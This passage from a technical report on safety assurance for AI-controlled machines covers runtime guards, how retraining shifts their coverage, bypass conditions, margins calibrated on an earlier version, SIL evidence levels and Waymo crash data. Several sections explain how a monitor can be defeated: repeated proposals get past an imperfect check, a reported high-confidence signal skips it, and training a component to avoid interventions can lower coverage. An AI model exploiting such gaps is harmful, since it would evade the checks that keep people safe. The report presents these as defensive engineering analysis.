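| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

The fifth version crashed 42 percent less often than the second by itself, but slightly more often with the monitor. This reversal occurred at all four traffic levels and was largest when the researchers doubled the number of vehicles. At that level, the fifth version had 26 percent fewer crashes alone but 18 percent more with the monitor. An assessor who reused the second version's coverage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth across all traffic levels, which is 39 percent below the actual 0.174.

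The drop in coverage is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 4 percent difference in crashes in light traffic could be due to chance. The car was very immature, and even the best version crashed about every 3 km without the monitor. All five versions came from one training run, and the method didn't allow the monitor to cause accidents by braking unnecessarily. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with a mature car.

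### How fewer hazards can mean more accidents

As an invented example, suppose a guard resolves 99 percent of easy hazards, such as a stationary lorry ahead, but only 20 percent of hard ones, such as a turn across oncoming traffic. The figures are per million kilometres.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 90 | 25 |
| Hard hazards | 10 | 15 |
| Accidents from easy hazards | 0.9 | 0.25 |
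| Accidents from hard hazards | 8 | 12 |
| Total accidents | 8.9 | 12.25 |
| Coverage | 91% | 69% |

Version 2 causes 60 percent fewer hazards, but the car has 38 percent more accidents. Training has mostly removed hazards that the guard would have resolved anyway. An assessor who reused the old coverage would predict 3.6 accidents, less than a third of the true number.

Accidents can fall even when coverage does. If version 2 had caused 25 easy and 10 hard hazards, coverage would still have fallen, to 76 percent, but accidents would also have fallen, to 8.25. The assessor should therefore check how many hazards of each kind get past the guard.

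The owner could miss the problem by relying on the guard's log. It shows successful interventions falling from about 91 to 28 per million kilometres, which looks like a great improvement. The rise in accidents is much harder to see, because 12 accidents in the first million kilometres, when the owner expected nine, could easily be bad luck.

Developers could make this worse by training the AI component to avoid interventions. Such training rewards the component only for removing hazards that the guard detects. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether it would lower the guard's coverage further.

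One can cautiously keep the multiplication by using the guard's coverage of the hardest kind of hazard. If that coverage is 20 percent, version 2's 40 hazards lead to at most 32 accidents. This limit holds for any mix of easy and hard hazards, but not if a new version causes a third kind that the guard can't resolve at all.

### When the promise holds

Wan and colleagues worked out what a guard needs for its guarantee to hold with any AI component. They start with a common kind of check that doesn't qualify. Suppose a planner proposes a manoeuvre and, if the monitor rejects it, proposes another. The monitor wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe proposals. If every proposal in the current situation is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* proposals is:

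1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of accepting an unsafe proposal and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 5 percent for one proposal, 40 percent for ten and 92 percent for 50. If the monitor makes the same error on all the proposals, retrying doesn't raise the chance. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and the chance for ten proposals is 50 percent. An update that lets the planner try more often can therefore make the monitor less effective even if the monitor's code stays the same.

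The remedy is to certify the whole set of allowed actions at once. For the reactor, the guard might allow every set-point from 120 to 165 °C. Whether that range contains an unsafe set-point does not depend on how many proposals the AI makes. An action counts as safe only if the fallback can still recover afterwards.

The first part of the theorem is about which actions the equipment carries out. The highest probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal, over all possible AI components, equals the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action. An unsafe proposal can get through only if the set contains an unsafe action, and in that case some possible AI component would choose it. The theorem is designed to cover even an AI component that knows the true state of the equipment and the guard's errors.

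The second part concerns accidents over a whole period of operation. It requires that the AI component has no way around the guard and that engineers have analysed the fallback in advance. The probability of an accident is then at most

Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the probability that the guard's estimate of the equipment's state is ever off by more than its stated error. Σε is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the guard miscalculates the allowed set from that estimate. η is the remaining risk in the analysis of the fallback. None of these terms depends on the AI component, so the limit holds even if someone replaces that component during operation.

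Suppose Γ is 10⁻⁵ and η is 10⁻⁶ for an hour's drive. If the allowed set comes from fixed rules that engineers have verified, ε is zero and the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the guard instead uses a statistical test that errs once in a million steps, and it runs ten steps a second, the hour's 36,000 steps add 36,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.6 percent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only for the state estimate. The error limits on that estimate must still hold jointly. If a guard tracks 13 independent quantities, each with 95 percent confidence, all 13 are within their limits only 51 percent of the time.

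The ban on bypasses applies to information that the AI component sends to the guard, as well as to wiring. A guard may safely narrow its certified set to the actions that the AI component suggests. But if the guard skips its check whenever the AI component reports high confidence, a component that always reports high confidence can bypass the check every time. The certificates described earlier, in which the AI component selects laser readings, are acceptable only if no selection can make a blocked lane look clear.

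#### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Certifying the whole set is necessary and sufficient to guarantee, for any AI component, that the equipment won't carry out unsafe proposals. It isn't necessary for preventing accidents, and is sufficient for that only together with the other two conditions. An action outside the safe set may not cause an accident, even though there is no proof that the fallback can recover from it. A car with a weaker guard can therefore be safe with a particular AI component, but the assessor then needs evidence about that component and has to renew the evidence after each update.

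This also explains the result of Terrosi and colleagues. Their monitor allowed many actions that ended in crashes, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions, and its performance depended on which of those actions the network chose. A guard that resolves every kind of hazard has the same coverage whatever the mix of hazards. The reactor's trip can come close to this for overheating if its limit allows for the worst set-point the optimiser can send. A car's guard in city traffic can't, partly because some dangerous situations produce the same readings as harmless ones.

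Even with a sound guard, the owner has to check how often an updated optimiser makes the trip act, because trips sometimes fail. A worse AI component also triggers the fallback more often. Wan and colleagues treat this as a loss of performance, which is fair only if their η includes the danger of the fallback itself, such as hard braking on a motorway.

### Margins measured with an earlier version

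A guard's settings can also depend on an old version of the AI component. Engineers often have only an approximate model of the equipment, so they measure the model's error during operation and add a margin to cover it. Those measurements come from the situations that one particular controller produced.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which such a margin fails completely. In the model, the control command has the opposite of its real effect. During calibration, the controller always pushes in one direction, and the system stays safe in every run. The engineer sets a margin that covers the model error in 90 percent of those runs and builds it into a filter. The filter pushes in the other direction, where the error is larger, so the margin is too small in every run. With the example's settings,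 the system always leaves its safe range.

Their remedy is to measure the error again after each update and add an allowance for the next one. The allowance is proportional to the largest difference between the old and new controllers' commands. It can grow exponentially with the period the guarantee covers, so the method suits small updates and short periods. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for adaptive cruise control. Changing the filter changes the driving situations that follow, so engineers must recalibrate or limit the error another way.

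Some developers retrain the monitor along with the AI component. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports that, among robot runs that had previously gone wrong, an update based on data from monitored runs cut the unsafe share from 46 percent to 0.6 percent. Both figures come from the same starting states, so they provide little evidence about other situations. A monitor that changes with every update also can't serve as the fixed part of a safety argument.

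### When the equipment changes instead

The safety argument can fail even if nobody changes the AI component. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a learned controller that steered a vehicle between ten obstacles. A filter kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance, which it calculated from the vehicle's mass and braking force. The researchers then varied the mass and braking force, as wear or a redesign might.

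With the filter's settings unchanged, the vehicle collided mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Cutting the braking force to a quarter, the weakest setting tested, makes the true braking distance four times as long as the filter assumes. Entering the correct values in the filter eliminated the collisions across the whole range, without retraining the controller. Retraining it afterwards made little difference in many cases. A maintenance department that fits different brakes therefore has to tell whoever maintains the filter.

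### What an old record is worth

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. A manufacturer with a long accident-free record will want to apply it to the next version, but under this view each version needs some road testing of its own.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much of the old record survives. The manufacturer wants 95 percent confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. If the assessor is already 90 percent confident, from the design and its verification, that the cars are 100 times safer than that, 69 million miles without a death are enough. The miles that a new version then needs depend on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

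| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 percent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The calculation uses only the belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, which is weaker than design confidence in the new version itself. An assessor who can justify that design confidence directly, for example because it rests on a sound guard that hasn't changed, may do better to assess the new version from scratch.

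The same caution applies when an owner replaces the guard with a supposedly better one. Suppose the old trip is known to have a pfd of 0.001, and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, if the assessor is wrong, the new trip fails on every demand. Under the formula in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), its expected pfd before any tests could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the old figure. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that even an assessor who is certain of the improvement can become too optimistic by using the old system's reliability as the starting point for evaluating tests of the new one.

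### A procedure for updates

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends testing each new version together with its monitor, filter and fallback. Better performance at the task isn't enough to establish safety. The developer can organise the work as follows:

1. Record what has changed, including the AI component's outputs, its computing load and the number of proposals it may make per decision. Confirm with checksums that the guard's code and settings are the same as before.
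2. Repeat the no-bypass test if the AI component has gained an output or connection, and the timing tests if it shares a chip with the guard.
3. Run the new version in simulation without the guard until it has caused several hundred hazards. Sort them by kind, then replay each one with the guard active.
4. Add up the accidents that remain for each kind of hazard, and compare the total with the limit in the safety case.
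5. Release the version to a few machines first, and extend its use as evidence builds up.

Step 3 has to use hazards that the new version causes, because the recorded emergencies used to check a changed guard contain the old version's mistakes. If the guard resolves all 300 of 300 new hazards, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its coverage is above 99 percent for that version. At 40 hazards per million kilometres, collecting them takes 7.5 million simulated kilometres. Starting the simulation in difficult situations is faster, but the developer then has to estimate how often those situations occur.

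For step 5, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction of accident-free operation. The method limits early risk but, like the staged approach used for aircraft, requires a justified degree of confidence at the start.

In service, the owner's record of each intervention should also include the kind of hazard, the remaining safety margin, and any rejected proposals and retries. The owner also needs a separate source of near misses, such as reports from remote staff or a sensor the guard doesn't use, because the guard can't log hazards it fails to detect. A higher intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse AI component. In some tests by Stolz and colleagues, the rate rose while the vehicle reached its goal at least as often as before.

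How much of the safety case the developer has to reopen depends on the change and on the guard:

| Change | Sound guard | Guard with partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained AI component with the same connections | Check the demand rate, unnecessary interventions and timing | Measure coverage again and recalculate the accident rate |
| More proposals per decision | Nothing further if the guard certifies the whole set | Recalculate the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through |
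| New output or connection | Reopen the no-bypass argument | The same, and measure coverage again |
| New city, road type or chemical product | Reopen the hazard list and the guard's assumptions | The same, and measure coverage again |
| Different brakes, load, valve or cooling | Recalculate the takeover point | The same, and measure coverage again |
| New guard software, limits, sensors or fallback | Reopen the whole argument for the guard | The same, and measure coverage again |

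For most retraining, the reactor's owner can use the first row and the middle column, as long as the optimiser's set-points stay within the range that the trip's limit allows for. A car maker whose guard only brakes for obstacles has to use the right-hand column, and should plan to measure coverage again with every release.

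## Assuring the AI itself when it cannot be kept out

A guard without AI can stop a driverless car for a stationary lorry, but it can't recognise a child about to step off the kerb. For hazards like this, the manufacturer has to rely on learned perception or give up the product. Supporters of the trustworthiness outlook therefore have a good case that engineers should assure the AI itself.

Automatic emergency braking, the best-known crude guard, roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. According to Waymo, these make up about a quarter of all crashes, so automatic braking prevents about one in eight crashes overall. Waymo reports about 80 percent fewer injury crashes for its driverless taxis, which depend on learned perception. If such figures are accurate, a rule that keeps AI out of safety functions leads to more deaths. About 40,000 people die on US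 roads each year. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

A crude guard can make a good AI driver less safe. Suppose the AI causes one serious crash per 100 million miles and a braking guard would prevent half of them, or one per 200 million miles. If one in 1,000 false brakings causes a serious crash, the guard does more harm than good once it brakes falsely more than once per 200,000 miles. As the AI improves, the guard has fewer crashes to prevent, so it must also raise fewer false alarms to be worth having.

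### Changing the task first

Before assuring a network, the designer should check whether changing the task would make an assured guard possible. The shuttle bus on its own track is the clearest example, and a lower speed can partly achieve the same effect. On cautious assumptions, the simulated laser guard described earlier could guarantee a stop for stationary obstacles at up to 43 km/h. Slowing from 50 km/h to 43 km/h adds about one minute to a 5 km trip that would otherwise take six. The guarantee doesn't cover a car that pulls out of a side street, so a separate lane achieves more than a lower speed.

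The designer can also narrow the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and times of day in which the car may drive. The car then has to detect when it is about to leave that domain. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car allowed to drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Satellite navigation can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but recognising fog may take computer vision. If that vision is learned, it may miss the fog and let the car keep driving outside its domain.

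Waymo's trouble with roadworks illustrates the difference. In April 2026, several of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, lists "failing to recognize the construction zone" as one possible cause. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on other streets. It said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

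A conventional map can enforce a ban on freeways but can't reliably enforce one on construction zones, because crews move the zones from night to night. A narrower domain therefore helps most when engineers can measure its boundary without AI. It also makes passengers' trips longer.

### Controlling how the network learns

Aviation regulators use the term "learning assurance" for the attempt to develop a network with the same discipline as conventional software. Since nobody can write a full specification, the training data take its place, and engineers control and document those data. The National Academies describe a process along these lines:

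1. The designers divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain with parked cars nearby.
2. For each scenario and each learned component, they set an accuracy target and specify how much data they need and how it must vary. Small training runs show how quickly errors fall as the data grow.
3. They train the component and trace its remaining errors to missing data, noisy sensors, wrong labels or things the sensors can't see.
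4. A separate team writes its own data requirements, collects its own test data and measures the error rate in every scenario.
5. The testers look for shortcuts by changing backgrounds and other irrelevant details. One network that was supposed to tell bears from dogs had learned to look for snow.

Separate targets for each scenario keep training from trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and let designers require fewer errors where the harm would be greater. The records also let an investigator trace a failure to a gap in the data.

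The process can't show that the catalogue is complete. Testers can only measure how well a component detects unfamiliar objects by using objects they already know about. They have to assume that these are representative of the unexpected objects the system will encounter, and the National Academies state that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

More data won't close the gap quickly either. If ten times as much data halves the error rate, going from 3 errors in 100 to one in a million takes about 10¹⁵ times as much data. Real networks may learn faster or slower, but the calculation shows why a steadily improving component can remain far from a strict target.

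The committee similarly compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close this gap alone. The comparison is loose, because the 97 percent appears to count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, and safety targets usually apply to an hour of operation rather than a single image. A car also sees the same pedestrian in many images. But the two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, and adjusting for these issues doesn't come close to closing that gap.

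### What the National Academies recommend

The National Academies don't propose to keep machine learning out of safety-critical systems. They call for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering, and for components redesigned to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. Their research agenda includes:

- tools for specifying and collecting training data, and shared test sets for safety-critical tasks
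- networks that give a reliable measure of their own uncertainty for each input
- ways to trace a wrong output to the training data, or to a situation outside the operating domain
- methods for detecting when a network has learned an accidental correlation
- verification methods that work on larger networks.

The committee also wants developers to disclose their training and test methods, and regulators to publish performance data. Systems that encounter new kinds of objects need a permanent process for detecting those objects, collecting data and retraining.

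Some of this is useful now. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and move closer until it can, but this works only if the network's output indicates when an identification is uncertain. The study describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, and most of its agenda covers what engineers would need before they could rely on a learned component. For now, the committee suggests additional safeguards, such as radar and lidar for when camera-based recognition fails. A supporter of the dependability outlook would give much the same advice.

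### Proofs about networks

A neural network is a long calculation, so a tool can prove facts about it. Suppose one neuron outputs *a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative. If *a* lies between 3 and 5 and *b* between 1 and 2, the output lies between 1 and 4. This one calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. In a real network the calculated limits get looser with each layer, so the tool also has to check separate cases for when a neuron is on and when it is off (outputting zero). With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so the tool needs ways to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

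The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had calculated the best advice for every encounter and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to reproduce the table. In 2017 a team at Stanford University used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. For example, the team proved that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

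This case was unusually favourable because the networks had only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, and the table already defined the right answers. The proof also assumed the inputs were correct, so it does not show that the network's advice is safe when a sensor misses the other aircraft.

Verification tools have since been applied to far larger networks. In 2022 their annual competition, VNN-COMP, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The properties concerned small changes to the pixels of particular images, so the proofs show only that the network's answer is stable under those changes. Even this stability is hard to achieve. According to the National Academies, networks under attack keep the right answer for little more than 70 percent of images on one established test.

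In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that applying formal verification directly to large general-purpose models still presents severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend verifying the interfaces around such a model instead. A designer can therefore use a proof as the main evidence for a small network that approximates a known function, such as a controller or a table, but at most as supporting evidence for a network that processes camera images.

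### Combining sensors and networks

Different sensors fail for different physical reasons. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar, so a car with both will usually miss fewer obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members. As explained earlier, though, nobody can show how much more reliable a particular combination is.

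Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more principled way to combine sensors, modelled on a theory of human perception. The car keeps a picture of its surroundings and predicts what each sensor should read next. Small errors correct the picture, and a large error triggers a slower and more thorough analysis. Suppose a vehicle the car has been following suddenly disappears. The analysis may conclude that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white truck against bright clouds. The car adds the suspected truck to its picture and changes lanes as a precaution. A system that analysed each image separately would see only an empty road. They think such a design justifies modest confidence, enough to support a claim that an assured backup will seldom have to act.

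### What driverless fleets have shown

Operating experience is the strongest evidence of trustworthiness because it comes from the whole car on real roads. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The published reductions imply the crash counts below. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human rates as known.

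| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 82% (79 to 85%) |

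Waymo's cars improve most on human drivers at junctions, where emergency braking helps least. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. In rear-end collisions, they had 88 injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

The intervals account only for random variation. The human figure for injuries includes a correction for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction falls from 82 to 74 percent. The comparison group also includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study of more than 25 million Waymo miles used a stricter comparison group, cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90 percent fewer injury claims.

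An outside study reached a similar result with less data. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed US crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The reduction is 68 percent, with an interval of about 60 to 76 percent by the same calculation as above. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. The result varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

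These figures cover only Waymo. IIHS could not calculate rates for other fleets because their companies don't publish driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but without their mileage it compares only the mix of crash types. A buyer therefore can't assume that another manufacturer's car will match Waymo's record.

### Fatal crashes

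Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. US drivers have a little over ten fatal crashes per billion miles, so about three would be expected in Waymo's 271 million. Even if none of Waymo's three serious crashes had been fatal, the test formula would give a 95 percent upper limit of 11 fatal crashes per billion miles, about the human rate. If all three had been fatal, the limit would be 29. The record is therefore strong evidence of fewer injuries but can't yet establish that the cars kill fewer people.

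Stronger claims need much longer records. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Its current pace is about 200 million miles a year.

| Claim about fatal crashes | Miles needed without one | Time at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 300 million | 1.5 years |
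| 10 times safer | 3 billion | 15 years |
| 100 times safer | 30 billion | 150 years |
| 1,000 times safer | 300 billion | 1,500 years |

A larger fleet would shorten these times. But Waymo's figures include crashes that other drivers cause, and over billions of miles some of those will be fatal however well its cars drive. So supporting the stricter claims would require someone to decide which deaths the car could have prevented.

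Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one driver at a time. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This supports the expectation of fewer deaths, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

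The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes definite conclusions difficult. Waymo answers that studies of emergency braking also combine different manufacturers' systems, and that recent miles make up most of its total. This is a fair defence of the average, but a safety case for the next release needs evidence about that release, and Waymo bases its release decisions on a separate safety case. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so the average does not measure safety there.

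### AI-written proofs for larger monitors

Proofs have taken so much work that designers had to keep monitors tiny. The seL4 operating-system kernel, verified in 2009, has about 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took about 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years. At that ratio, a monitor of 2,000 lines would need 46,000 lines of proof. In 2026 AI systems became far better at writing long proofs that a computer can check, which should greatly reduce the effort.

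An engineer can rely on a proof written by an AI without trusting the AI, because a small conventional program, the proof checker, examines every step and rejects the proof if one is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to designs in general, arguing that a design's origin doesn't matter if it passes an assured verification tool. In the process they describe, a language model translates an informal requirement into a formal one, the tool reports any errors, and the model tries again until the result passes.

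Larger verified monitors could fill several of the gaps described earlier. A certificate checker could let evidence build up over several laser scans, and a proof could cover how the laser guard filters out noise and groups points into objects. The benefit would come mainly from better coverage. In the earlier car planner example, raising coverage from 90 to 99 percent would cut the accident rate from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ an hour, excluding accidents from shared causes.

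People still have to read the statement the AI has proved. If the AI translates "brake in time" into a weaker formal requirement, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong thing. A larger monitor has a longer specification, with more room for mistakes like the one that blanked the Airbus pilots' displays. The proof also assumes that the braking model is accurate and that the processor finishes on time.

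For perception, engineers lack a formal statement of what to prove. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that the car brakes for every pedestrian within 30 m. "Pedestrian" needs a definition in terms of sensor readings. If it means whatever the network labels as a pedestrian, the proof may succeed, but it won't cover a person the network misses. If it means a real person, the engineer needs a description of how people appear to the camera, which nobody can write and a better prover wouldn't supply. The laser guard avoids the problem because engineers can define "anything at least half a metre high" geometrically. Zheng and colleagues likewise want independent checks of AI output wherever someone can formally specify what counts as correct.

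### Replies from the dependability side

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome more reliable AI but distinguish it from assurance, which requires a justified limit on how often the system fails. They think the public will want cars far safer than human drivers, and they quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who noted that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. By that standard, cars that cut deaths by 90 percent wouldn't be safe enough. But this is a prediction about public opinion, and a regulator who kept such cars off the road because of it would have to justify about 2,880 deaths a year that they could have prevented.

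Their technical reply is harder to answer. Difficult situations seem to keep arising, so a long record in familiar conditions gives limited protection against the next unfamiliar one. Waymo's freeway incidents fit this pattern, since its cars still entered construction zones after the first round of corrections.

The crash statistics also don't show that guards are unnecessary, because they compare a complete driverless car with human drivers, not the same car with and without an assured backup. A manufacturer could accept everything in Waymo's tables and still add a backup, provided the backup's false braking is rare enough.

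The two sides come closest to agreeing on learning from experience. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. Aviation works this way. Operators report incidents, investigators examine them, and the regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Driverless cars lack part of this system. IIHS concludes that current US data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, and companies don't have to report their mileage. Requiring them to report it would cost little and help both sides.

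### How much evidence is enough

The evidence a learned component needs depends on how much risk reduction the safety case claims for it. The table is a practical judgement that no standard has adopted. Its testing amounts come from the formula used throughout this report, assuming 95 percent confidence and no failures.

| Credit claimed for the AI | Minimum testing of the final version | Evidence that would be enough |
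|---|---|---|
| None (an extra layer) | None for reliability | Proof or tests that it can't disable other protection, and a measured false-alarm rate |
| SIL 1 | 30 demands, or 300,000 hours | Randomly chosen, realistic tests by a separate team, with full learning-assurance records |
| SIL 2 | 300 demands, or 3 million hours | The same, with different kinds of sensor, measured joint failures and an operating domain whose boundary needs no AI to detect |
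| SIL 3 | 3,000 demands, or 30 million hours | For a small network with a complete specification, a proof as well as the tests. For learned perception, nothing yet available, so an assured guard has to supply the difference |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 demands, or 300 million hours | Nothing yet available. Use an assured guard or change the task |

Meeting these numbers of demands is harder than it looks because testers have to draw the situations at random from real use, so 3,000 convenient test scenes don't count. Above SIL 1, the developer would also have to justify to the assessor why AI is used at all, as explained earlier.

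Waymo's record, the largest published for driverless cars, covers 271.3 million miles, which would take about 9 million hours at an average of 30 mph. With three serious crashes in that time, the record by itself supports a serious-crash rate below about one per million hours, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The comparison is rough because a SIL applies to one safety function in one version, while the record covers whole cars and many versions.

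If the manufacturer needs a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, an assured guard has to resolve at least 99 percent of the dangerous situations that the AI still causes. The manufacturer has to measure this share on the improved AI's own mistakes and reduce the speed or the operating domain if it is below 99 percent.
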